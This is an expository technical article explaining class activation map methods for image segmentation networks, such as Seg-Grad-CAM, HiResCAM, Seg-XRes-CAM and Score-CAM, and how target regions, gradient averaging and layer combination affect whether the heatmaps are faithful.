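# Class activation maps for segmentation networks and how combining layers affects their reliability

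## Segmentation networks, class activation maps and what it means for a map to be reliable

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image a neural network relied on when it recognised a particular class, such as "dog" or "road". Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and later adapted them to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel.

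Researchers are interested in the maps because neural networks can give right answers for bad reasons. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite models that recognised horses by copyright watermarks and pneumonia by metal tokens. Testing accuracy on similar images will not expose such a shortcut, because the test images contain the watermark too. A heatmap might, but only if it shows the features that the network uses. Little research has checked whether heatmaps do this for segmentation networks. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, report that researchers almost always judge the maps by whether they look convincing.

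### From an image to a score for every pixel

Many segmentation networks follow the design of the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in *U-Net* (2015) for biomedical images. *Region of Interest based Medical Image Compression* (2025) still describes it as the standard model for many segmentation problems. The U-Net is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small filters over grids of numbers and produces one new grid per filter. Each filter's output is a channel, and the grid of values that a channel produces for a given image is a feature map. A single value in that grid is an activation.

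The first half of the U-Net is the encoder, which its designers called the contracting path. It repeats a block of two convolutions with 3×3 filters, each followed by a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. After each block, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square. This halves the height and width of the grids, so each position summarises a wider patch of the image. The number of grids, or channels, doubles at the same point. The encoder ends at the bottleneck, where the grids are smallest, with 32×32 positions in the example that Ronneberger and colleagues draw. The second half, the decoder, then enlarges the grids in steps, halving the number of channels at each one.

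Enlarging a small grid cannot restore the fine detail lost in pooling. The U-Net therefore copies feature maps from the encoder and joins them to the decoder's maps at the matching stage, through links called skip connections. These links make the output harder to explain, because some information reaches it without passing through the bottleneck, and a heatmap built from the bottleneck alone leaves that information out.

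At the final layer every pixel position holds 64 numbers. A 1×1 convolution, which is simply a weighted sum of those 64 numbers with a separate set of weights for each class, turns them into one raw score per class. That raw score is a logit. Write $y_{ij}^c$ for the logit of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. A function called softmax then converts the logits at each pixel into probabilities that add up to one:

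$$p_{ij}^c = \frac{\exp(y_{ij}^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y_{ij}^{c'})}$$

The network labels each pixel with its most probable class. For 20 classes, a 500 by 500 pixel output contains five million logits, while a classifier produces 20.

### Class activation maps for image classifiers

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original method, which depends on a classifier with an unusually simple final stage. After the last convolutional layer, the classifier reduces each feature map to its average over all positions, a step known as global average pooling. The score of a class is a weighted sum of those averages, with weights learned in training.

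Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues leave out the constant divisor in the average, which gives the score as

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The two forms differ only in the order of addition. In the second, the inner sum, $\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, is the contribution of position $(i,j)$ to the class score, and these contributions form the map. If "dog" has weight 2 for one channel and −1 for another, a position where those channels have activations 3 and 1 contributes 5. The contributions add up exactly to the class score because Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero. This property is called conservativeness. Enlarging the grid of contributions to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

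The method restricts the network's architecture. To use it on well-known classifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the classifiers' final layers, add global average pooling and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1 to 2%. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) lifted the restriction by taking the weights from gradients.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes. If one activation rises by 0.01, the rest of its layer stays the same, and the logit for "dog" rises by 0.03, the gradient is about 3. A negative gradient means that raising the activation lowers the logit. Computing the gradients for all the activations in a layer takes little compute because it requires only a single backward pass. Gradients describe only small changes, so we can't use a large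 gradient to work out what the logit would be if the feature vanished from the image.

Grad-CAM starts from the logit $y^c$ of the class in question and computes its gradient with respect to every activation in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. It then averages the gradients within each channel, over all $Z$ positions of the grid, to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \left(\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k\right)}{Z}$$

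With these weights it adds up the feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only what counts in favour of the class, because they argue that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than just the class and located objects less well. The resulting map is coarse, with only 14×14 cells for the two older classifiers they mention. Interpolation enlarges this grid to fit a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across. Much of a typical heatmap's smoothness comes from this enlargement.

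Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM for the kind of classifier that Zhou and colleagues used. Global average pooling weights all positions equally, so the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ everywhere in channel $k$, and averaging it changes nothing. The constant $1/Z$ disappears when the map is rescaled for display. In other networks, the gradients within a channel can differ from place to place, even in sign, and averaging discards those differences. Draelos and Carin object that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places the network did not use.

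### What changes when the output is a grid

Grad-CAM needs a single number to differentiate, but a segmentation network outputs one for every pixel and class, so someone has to choose what to differentiate. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) describes a general approach in which each output pixel has its own explanation and these are added up with weights, which are zero outside a target region $M$. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020), the first adaptation of Grad-CAM to segmentation, sums the logits over $M$. The choice of $M$ determines what is explained. Dreyer and colleagues explain a whole bus in one example and only its wheels in another, and there is no reason to expect the two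 explanations to be the same.

When a segmentation network labels a pixel, any input pixel may in principle contribute, including ones far away. Dreyer and colleagues show a case where a network relied partly on a hurdle to segment the horse jumping it. An explanation may therefore have to include areas well outside the target region.

A heatmap also adds less information for a segmentation network than for a classifier. When a classifier outputs the word "dog", a heatmap that outlines the dog adds its location, but a segmentation network's output already includes the outline. Dreyer and colleagues complain that heatmaps for these networks often resemble the predicted mask and so give little insight. In a U-Net that they trained on street scenes, Vinogradova and colleagues found that the closer a decoder layer was to the output, the more its heatmap looked like the output mask. Such a heatmap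 may still be correct, because the network may have used only the object's own pixels. But the method may instead have merely reproduced the output, and a reader can't tell which from the heatmap alone.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The choice of CAM method greatly affects the heatmap. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) applied seven CAM variants to a U-Net that locates crack tips, and the heatmaps differed considerably, more than expected from earlier work on classifiers. The seven heatmaps are unlikely to all be accurate accounts of what the network relied on, so choosing among them requires a standard.

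*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two easily confused standards for explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper is about language software, but its terms also apply to images. A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the network's output depends on.

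Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured how much a segmentation network's labels depend on other objects in the scene. They took a network trained on a large collection of everyday scenes, erased one object at a time from the images and filled the hole with generated background. They then compared the network's labels for the rest of the scene before and after, using intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Erasing a car changed the IoU for road by more than a set threshold in 21% of cases, and for sidewalk in 22%.

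One might suspect the generated background of confusing the network. Shetty and colleagues reply that the damage was confined to particular pairs of classes, whereas faulty filling should have caused trouble whatever they erased. They also looked at unedited photographs:

| Validation images | Road IoU | Sidewalk IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 258 with a car | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 149 without a car | 0.68 | 0.40 |

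The second comparison is weaker on its own, because photographs without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, such as country lanes or odd camera angles. Retraining the network on images with objects erased raised the scores on the car-free photographs only to 0.72 and 0.46. The erasure results are not affected by those other differences, and they show fairly clearly that the network used cars to tell road from sidewalk in a substantial minority of images.

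In one of those images, a faithful heatmap for the class "road" has to put weight on the cars, which will look like a mistake to anyone who expects the road to light up. A map that covers the roadway but not the cars will look right, but it will hide a dependence that Shetty and colleagues call potentially catastrophic in a self-driving car. Reliance on context is not always a fault. The same network often relabelled a pot once the plant in it was gone, which Shetty and colleagues consider reasonable, since an empty pot looks rather like a trash can. A faithful map would still show the plant.

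The confusion also affects how researchers measure explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that, for language models, researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely an explanation matches what human annotators marked. The equivalent for images is the overlap between a heatmap and the labelled object. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that such overlap does not measure what influenced the decision. In the road example, this measure would lower the faithful map's score for every car the map included.

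Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe a network's reasons and compare a map with them. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues checked it indirectly for classifiers by masking patches of 2,510 images, recording how much each mask changed the class score, and testing whether Grad-CAM ranked the patches in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These results support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the methods it was compared with, but a correlation of 0.254 leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Other checks remove the pixels that a map ranks highest or examine the method's algebra, and each relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that verdicts on the faithfulness of language-model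 explanations can vary with the task and the model, and calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

### Maps as training labels

Much of the literature that mentions both class activation maps and segmentation is about weakly supervised segmentation, which uses the maps to make training data. Labelling every pixel of a training image by hand is slow and expensive, while a label for the whole image, such as "contains a bird", takes a moment. Researchers therefore train an ordinary classifier on these image-level labels, compute its class activation maps, and clean them up into rough masks. They then train a segmentation network on the masks as if a person had drawn them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) describes this as the standard multi-stage pipeline, and Selvaraju and colleagues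 had already used Grad-CAM this way, as well as for explanation. Because the maps come from the classifier, they don't explain how the segmentation network works.

The two uses also call for different qualities. *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists the usual complaints about these maps as labels, which are that they cover only the most distinctive part of an object and that they highlight things that tend to appear with it, such as a chimney in a picture labelled "smoke". *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) shows a map for "bird" that highlights the head and largely misses the body. That map is a defective training label, but it may be exactly right as an explanation if the classifier relied on the head. Highlighting the chimney may likewise be right if the classifier relied on the chimney. Methods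 that spread the map over the whole bird produce better labels but could well produce worse explanations.

*Toward Efficient Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation Using Only Low-Magnification Histopathological Images* (2026) uses a tissue-segmentation system that derives rough masks from several layers of a classifier to narrow the gap between patch-level labels and pixel-level masks. If the final segmentation improves, combining layers has served that purpose, but the improvement is not evidence that maps combined across the layers of a segmentation network are faithful to that network.

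## How a class activation map is built for a segmentation output

Seg-Grad-CAM, Vinogradova and colleagues' adaptation of Grad-CAM, changes only the score that is differentiated. It therefore still has Grad-CAM's main fault, the averaging of gradients, which several later methods are designed to correct.

### Seg-Grad-CAM step by step

The user picks a class $c$, a layer of the network and a target region $M$, which is a set of pixels in the output. The network processes the image once, and the logits of class $c$ over the region add up to a single number:

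$$Y_M^c = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y_{ij}^c$$

A backward pass gives the gradient of $Y_M^c$ with respect to every activation in the chosen layer, and the remaining steps are those of Grad-CAM:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial Y_M^c}{\partial A_{uv}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

For the layer, Vinogradova and colleagues preferred the bottleneck of their U-Net, which they found more informative than the layers near the output.

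Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, rewrite this formula to show how a region's map relates to its pixels. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so before the ReLU the map for a region is simply the sum of the maps for its individual pixels:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k = \sum_{(r,s) \in M} \; \sum_k \left(\frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial y_{rs}^c}{\partial A_{uv}^k}\right) A^k$$

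Every pixel in $M$ counts equally. If $M$ contains one car of 9,000 pixels and another of 1,000, the larger car supplies nine tenths of the terms, and the map may show little about the smaller one. Pixels can also cancel, because the ReLU comes last. If a position has the value 3 in one pixel's map and −3 in another's, the map for the two pixels together is zero there, even though the position matters to both. A user who suspects this can split the region and compute a map for each part.

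### Choosing the target region

Vinogradova and colleagues allow $M$ to be a single pixel, all the pixels of one object, or the whole image. For a single pixel, the map shows what raises the class score there. For an object, it shows what raises the total class score over the object's pixels. For the whole image, the total also includes the scores of pixels where the class is absent.

The whole image is a common choice. MathWorks' *Explore Semantic Segmentation Network Using Grad-CAM*, a worked example, sums over every pixel of a street scene. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* averages the logits over the entire output, on the grounds that this retains the most information. Whether that helps depends on the size of the object. The crack-tip images are 256 by 256 pixels, and the training labels mark each tip with a 5 by 5 square. A prediction of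 that size would fill 25 of 65,536 pixels, less than 0.04% of the output. Nearly all the crack-tip logits in the average therefore come from pixels with no crack tip. The resulting map shows what raises the crack-tip score across the image, which may differ a good deal from what led the network to put the tip where it did.

The same difficulty affects an example from Vinogradova and colleagues. They set $M$ to all the pixels of a street scene, chose the class "sky", and got a map that was brightest on a tree. They suggest that the tree may help the network recognise sky. That could be right, but the total over $M$ also includes the sky logits at the tree's own pixels, so we can't tell from the map whether the tree mattered to the pixels that the network labelled as sky. Restricting $M$ to the pixels labelled as sky would have been a more direct test.

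A user who wants to explain a whole object also has to choose between the predicted mask and the true mask. Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, take $M$ from the network's prediction, so their region for "car" contains every pixel that the network labelled as car, rightly or wrongly. They warn that errors in the segmentation carry over into the map and make it harder to interpret. Sakib and colleagues use the true mask from the dataset and choose the object class that covers the most pixels in each photograph, so $M$ is never empty. If the network misses a car altogether, the predicted mask is empty and there is nothing to differentiate.

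The predicted and true masks differ exactly where the network makes mistakes. In the MathWorks example, the network labels some road near the tyres of parked cars as car. The predicted mask for "car" includes that strip of road, so the map mixes the causes of the mistake with the causes of many correct labels. The true mask leaves the strip out, so its map does not explain the mistake. A map meant to explain it should use the strip alone as $M$. If the network instead misses part of a car, the true mask includes pixels that the network assigned to another class, so the map partly shows support for a label that the network did not give. True masks also exist only for images that someone has labelled, so they are unavailable for most images a network processes in use.

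### Logits or probabilities

Vinogradova and colleagues sum logits, while the MathWorks example sums the probabilities that come out of the softmax. Sometimes the reason is only convenience. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, have found classifier implementations that use probabilities, and they note that the logits of a model supplied by someone else may be hard to get at. But the two choices can give different maps. At any one pixel, the gradient of the probability is

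$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A} = p^c \left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_{c'} p^{c'} \frac{\partial y^{c'}}{\partial A}\right)$$

The term in brackets compares class $c$ with the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A feature that raises the logits of all classes by the same amount has no effect on the label. The gradient of the "road" logit with respect to that feature is still positive, but the gradient of the "road" probability is zero. Probabilities are therefore better for explaining why the network chose one class over the others.

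Using probabilities instead of logits also changes how much each pixel counts. With two classes, the gradient of a pixel's probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 where the network is undecided and about 0.01 where it is 99% sure, so an undecided pixel gets about 25 times the weight. Summing probabilities over an object therefore gives a map that largely reflects the pixels where the network is uncertain, which often lie along the object's edge. Summing probabilities over the whole image is more selective than summing logits, because the many pixels where the class is clearly absent contribute almost nothing.

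*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the difference for a classifier, using a map of "cat" in a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map highlighted both animals when the method used raw logits, and the cat when it used values after a softmax. This is a single picture, and the method doesn't use gradients, but the result fits the algebra, since many features that raise the score for "cat" presumably also raise the score for "dog".

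### How averaging loses the position

Seg-Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which applies at every position of the grid. A small example shows the trouble with this. Take a layer with one channel and a grid of 2 by 2, and suppose that the activations and the gradients of the target score are

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial Y_M^c}{\partial A} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

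The gradient is zero at the top left, so a small change in the activation there leaves the target score as it was. Only the bottom right has any effect. The average of the four gradients is 0.5, and the map is

$$0.5 \times \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The map peaks at the top left, where the gradient is zero, because the channel happens to be most active there.

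This error may be modest in a classifier, whose score usually draws on the whole image, but it is more serious in a segmentation network. Each output pixel depends only on a limited part of the input, called its receptive field, unless the network's layers reach across the entire image. Activations with no path to the target pixel have a gradient of exactly zero, but averaging still gives them the channel's common weight, so they can appear in the heatmap. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmap can extend beyond the receptive field, because the target pixel only determines the weights, while the feature maps cover the whole image. They suggest restricting the heatmap to the area directly relevant to $M$, but leave this for later work.

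In an extreme case, a photograph shows two identical cars in identical surroundings, one at each end of a street. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so changing the target from the left car to the right one just shifts the grid of gradients sideways, as long as the distance between the cars fits the network's pooling steps and neither car is close to the edge of the image. This shift doesn't change the grid's average, so Seg-Grad-CAM gives the same map for both targets, and a map that highlights one car also highlights the other.

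Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, conclude that Seg-Grad-CAM cannot explain a region within a segmentation. They point out that it gives the top left and bottom right corners of an image the same weight, even though the top left is unlikely to affect the label of something in the bottom right. Their conclusion is a little too strong. Real cars differ, so their channel weights differ too, and the map will change somewhat with the target. But the target's position has no direct effect on which parts of the image the map highlights.

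Averaging can also remove a channel from the map even though the score depends on it. If a channel's gradients are 3 at one position, −3 at another and zero elsewhere, their average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the map despite affecting the score at two positions. More generally, Draelos and Carin observe that under Grad-CAM, each channel's contribution to the map must either keep the pattern of its feature map or invert all of it. They suspect that the averaging step came from the original CAM, where the network's own pooling layer justified it.

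### Weighting each position by its own gradient

The obvious repair is to leave the average out. Draelos and Carin proposed this for classifiers under the name HiResCAM, which multiplies every activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication position by position. In the example above, the result is

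$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \odot \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the map lights up only the position that affects the score.

Rheude and colleagues carried this over to segmentation as Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM, by putting the sum of logits over $M$ in place of the single class score:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial Y_M^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)$$

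The formula for the weights in their paper omits the derivative sign from the numerator, evidently a misprint. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues use the same weighting without the ReLU. They had noticed that the averaged map for road markings highlighted nearly every pixel of a driving scene, which seemed implausible for such thin stripes.

Elementwise weighting guarantees that a position with a gradient of zero has a value of zero in the map, so positions with no path to the target are not highlighted before the map is enlarged. The map still isn't exact, because an activation with a gradient of zero might matter if it changed a lot. An activation of zero also gives a product of zero however steep the gradient is, so the map can't show that the network responded to the absence of a feature. Draelos and Carin prove a stronger guarantee for HiResCAM, but only at the last convolutional layer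 of classifiers that end in one fully connected layer.

The coarse grid at the bottleneck also limits the map. Each position summarises a wide patch of the image, but enlarging the map assigns that position's whole value to a much smaller block. Rheude and colleagues report that the method fails when the input images are very small, because the deepest layer has too few grid positions left. Halving an image 128 pixels wide four times leaves 8 positions across. At the other extreme, applying the HiResCAM formula to the input image itself gives an older method, Gradient * Input, whose maps Draelos and Carin describe as too noisy to tell one class from another.

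### A window between the two extremes

Hasany and colleagues had a similar idea but kept some of the averaging. Their Seg-XRes-CAM divides the grid of gradients into windows of $h$ by $w$ positions, reduces each window to one number, enlarges the result to the original grid, and only then multiplies it by the activations:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\left(\mathrm{Pool}_{h \times w}\left(\frac{\partial Y_M^c}{\partial A^k}\right)\right) \odot A^k\right)$$

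A 1 by 1 window changes nothing, so the formula is the same as in Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM. Averaging over a window as large as the grid gives every position the same weight, which produces the Seg-Grad-CAM formula.

A 4 by 4 grid whose gradient is 8 at one position and zero elsewhere shows what happens in between, assuming the enlargement just repeats each value.

| Window | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
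| 1 by 1 | 8 at the original position |
| 2 by 2 | 2 at each of the four positions in its window |
| 4 by 4 | 0.5 at all sixteen positions |

The averaging error still occurs, but only within a window. With a bottleneck of 14 by 14 positions and a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 2 by 2 window spans 32 pixels and a 4 by 4 window spans 64. Hasany and colleagues tried both sizes. They wanted the coarser option because they found the finest maps too sparse to include everything the network needs for its prediction. They also warn that a larger window makes the map less precise about location.

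The user can reduce a window to its largest value instead of its mean, which may change the sign of the weight. If a window contains the gradients −5, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is −1 and the maximum is 1, so the same activations would count against the class with the mean and for it with the maximum. With maximum pooling, a full-size window doesn't reproduce Seg-Grad-CAM. In the 2 by 2 example, it would give a weight of 2 rather than 0.5. Rheude and colleagues regard the window as an extra setting to choose, and their method doesn't use one.

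### Grad-CAM++

Other researchers had already developed many variants of Grad-CAM for classifiers, and most of these need only a new definition of the score. Grad-CAM++ was meant to cope better with several objects of the same class. It replaces the plain average by a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Write $g_{ij}^k$ for the gradient at position $(i,j)$ of channel $k$. The channel's weight is

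$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^k \, \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}^k), \qquad a_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}^k \sum_{u,v} A_{uv}^k}$$

with $a_{ij}^k$ set to zero where the gradient is zero. Lerma and Lucas found that the second term in the denominator is usually small, so that the factors $a_{ij}^k$ come out close to one half. In one image they mostly lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and a test on 10,000 images gave a similar picture, apart from some wild outliers. If the factors are all about the same, Grad-CAM++ amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging. There is still one weight per channel, so the loss of position remains. In the 2 by 2 example, Grad-CAM++ gives a weight of 1/6 and a map that again peaks at the top left.

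To adapt the method to segmentation, *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* replaces the class score with the mean logit over the output. Using the sum instead of the mean would only multiply a Grad-CAM map by a constant, but it matters for Grad-CAM++. Suppose the second term in the denominator of the Grad-CAM++ weighting factor is 0.1 when the score is a mean over 10,000 pixels. The weighting factor is then 1/2.1, or about 0.48. If the score is the sum over the same pixels, every gradient is 10,000 times larger, so the term becomes 1,000 and the weighting factor falls to about 0.001.

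At that scale the factor nearly cancels the gradient it multiplies, so large and small positive gradients count almost equally. Lerma and Lucas's finding that Grad-CAM++ is practically Grad-CAM with positive gradients may therefore not hold for a segmentation network whose logits are summed over a large region. They already objected that the formula depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and in segmentation the size of $M$ can change that scale from one object to the next.

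### Methods that do without gradients

Another problem with gradients, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a large one needn't indicate a large contribution. In one of their examples, the channel covering a dog's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight of the three they compared, but showing the classifier only that part of the picture raised the class score the least. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM therefore set the weights by experiment.

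Ablation-CAM sets one channel to zero, lets the network finish its calculation, and records how far the score falls. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the weight as the relative drop,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S^c - S_k^c}{S^c}$$

where $S_k^c$ is the score without channel $k$. Score-CAM changes the image instead. It enlarges a channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the areas where the channel is active remain visible. The network then processes this masked image. The channel's importance is its score minus the score for a baseline image, and a softmax across the channels turns these differences into weights that add up to one. Both methods finish in the usual way, by adding up the weighted feature maps.

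A segmentation network has no single score that could fall, so the adapted versions need a substitute. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* suggests two, the logits taken together over the output and the Dice overlap. The Dice overlap of two masks $P$ and $Q$ is twice the number of pixels they share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(P, Q) = \frac{2\,|P \cap Q|}{|P| + |Q|}$$

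The Dice overlap between two masks is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. Suppose the network labels 100 pixels as car, but only 80 after a channel is removed, and 72 pixels are in both masks. The Dice overlap is then (2 × 72)/(100 + 80) = 0.8, and the intersection over union is 72/(100 + 80 − 72) ≈ 0.67.

If the comparison is with the network's original mask, the overlap before any change is 1, and the channel in this example gets an Ablation-CAM weight of 0.2. This weight measures only changes in the labels, so a channel whose removal lowers every car logit without changing any label gets a weight of zero, although a weight computed from the logits would reflect the change. Dice also ignores the direction of a change. If removing a second channel makes the car mask spread from 100 pixels to 150, the overlap is 200/250, again 0.8. This channel also gets a weight of 0.2,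 even though it opposed the car label and the first channel supported it.

Logits keep the direction but cause other problems. The relative drop in Ablation-CAM makes sense for a positive score, where a fall in the total from 20 to 10 gives a weight of 0.5. But logits can be negative, and a fall from −10 to −20 gives a weight of −1, as though the channel had counted against the class. Score-CAM is again sensitive to scale. If two channels differ by 0.01 in their mean logit, the softmax gives them almost equal weights. If the logits are summed over 1,000 pixels instead, the difference is 10, and one weight is about 22,000 times the other. Because anyone who adapts these methods has to settle such details, two implementations of Score-CAM for a segmentation network could produce quite different maps.

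Both methods also use a single weight per channel, so in the 2 by 2 example no positive weight could move the peak away from the top left. In practice, Score-CAM reduces this problem somewhat, because a channel that is active only far from the target blacks out the target and will probably get a low score. A channel that is active both at the target and far from it is not penalized in this way.

Eigen-CAM needs no adaptation because it doesn't use a score. It displays the first principal component of the feature maps, which is their main pattern of variation. For a given image and layer, the map is therefore the same for every class and every choice of $M$. It may show what the network responds to in general, but it can't explain why a region got one label rather than another.

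### What each method costs

Hasany and colleagues note that Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM each need one forward and one backward pass. The size of $M$ doesn't change this, because both methods sum the logits before taking the gradient. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need an additional forward pass for each channel, and the original U-Net has 1,024 channels at its bottleneck. The table also includes RISE, which hides random parts of the image and weights each mask by the result. Hasany and colleagues used 2,000 masks per map and Dice overlap as the weight.

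| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation-CAM, 1,024 channels | 1,025 | 0 |
| Score-CAM, 1,024 channels | 1,026 | 0 |
| RISE, 2,000 masks | 2,001 | 0 |

Processing the altered images in batches saves time, and Ablation-CAM only has to rerun the layers after the one it changes, but the difference in running time is still large. When Sakib and colleagues timed elementwise weighting against methods that mask parts of the image, elementwise weighting was the fastest, and repeated passes took up most of the others' computing time. Rheude and colleagues mention running time as a drawback of all these methods compared with their counterparts for classifiers.

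Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM can take less computation than gradient-based methods when a user wants many maps of the same image. Gradient-based methods need another backward pass for each new target region, so making a separate map for every pixel of a 256 by 256 output takes 65,536 backward passes. The forward passes of Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't depend on the target. Each one yields the logits for all pixels and all classes, so if those logits are stored, the same set of about a thousand passes provides the weights for any region.

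## How layers are combined and gradients smoothed

The methods described so far each build a map from a single layer. The bottleneck of a U-Net gives a coarse map, and a layer near the image gives a detailed one that is often hard to read. Multi-layer aggregation computes maps at several layers and combines them into one. Smoothing averages or filters either the gradients or the finished map to suppress variation that the user assumes is noise. Neither step changes the network, so they can make a map more faithful only by correcting errors in the map, and it isn't always clear that what they remove is an error.

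### What researchers mean by noise

Gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical images. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues, 2024) describes maps of plain gradients as noisy and sensitive to small changes in the input. One cause is the ReLU. A unit that computes max(0, x − 1) has a gradient of 0 at x = 0.99 and 1 at x = 1.01, although its output rises by only 0.01. A network contains many such units, so a change too small to see can switch some of them on or off and change the gradients while every label stays the same.

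Gradients can also vanish where a feature matters a lot. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) attribute this to saturation, which occurs where an activation function such as the sigmoid or the ReLU has become flat, and say that it leaves gaps in the map. For example, a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, gives 0.998 for an input of 6. Removing the feature behind that input would lower the output to 0.5, but the gradient at 6 is only about 0.002, so a gradient-based map will hardly show the feature. Saturation is usually discussed together with noise, but it causes a loss of signal, which averaging the map with its neighbours won't restore.

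In the shallow layers, those near the image, gradients also change abruptly from one pixel to the next. *CG-fusion CAM* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small square. During backpropagation, the position that held the largest value receives the whole gradient, and the other positions get zero. With 2×2 squares, at least three quarters of the gradients just before a pooling step are therefore zero, and a map that weights each position by its own gradient shows scattered dots. Han and colleagues wanted to outline laser damage on large optical components, but the scattered maps split single damage sites into several pieces.

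Those zeros are correct, however, because a small change to a value that isn't the largest in its square has no effect on the pooled result. The gradient is calculated exactly and has no measurement error. Han and colleagues worked with VGG-16, an image classifier in which everything passes through the pooling steps. In a U-Net, the skip connections carry the encoder's feature maps to the decoder from before the pooling step, so a value that pooling discards can still affect the output. Its gradient need not be zero, and the scatter may well be milder.

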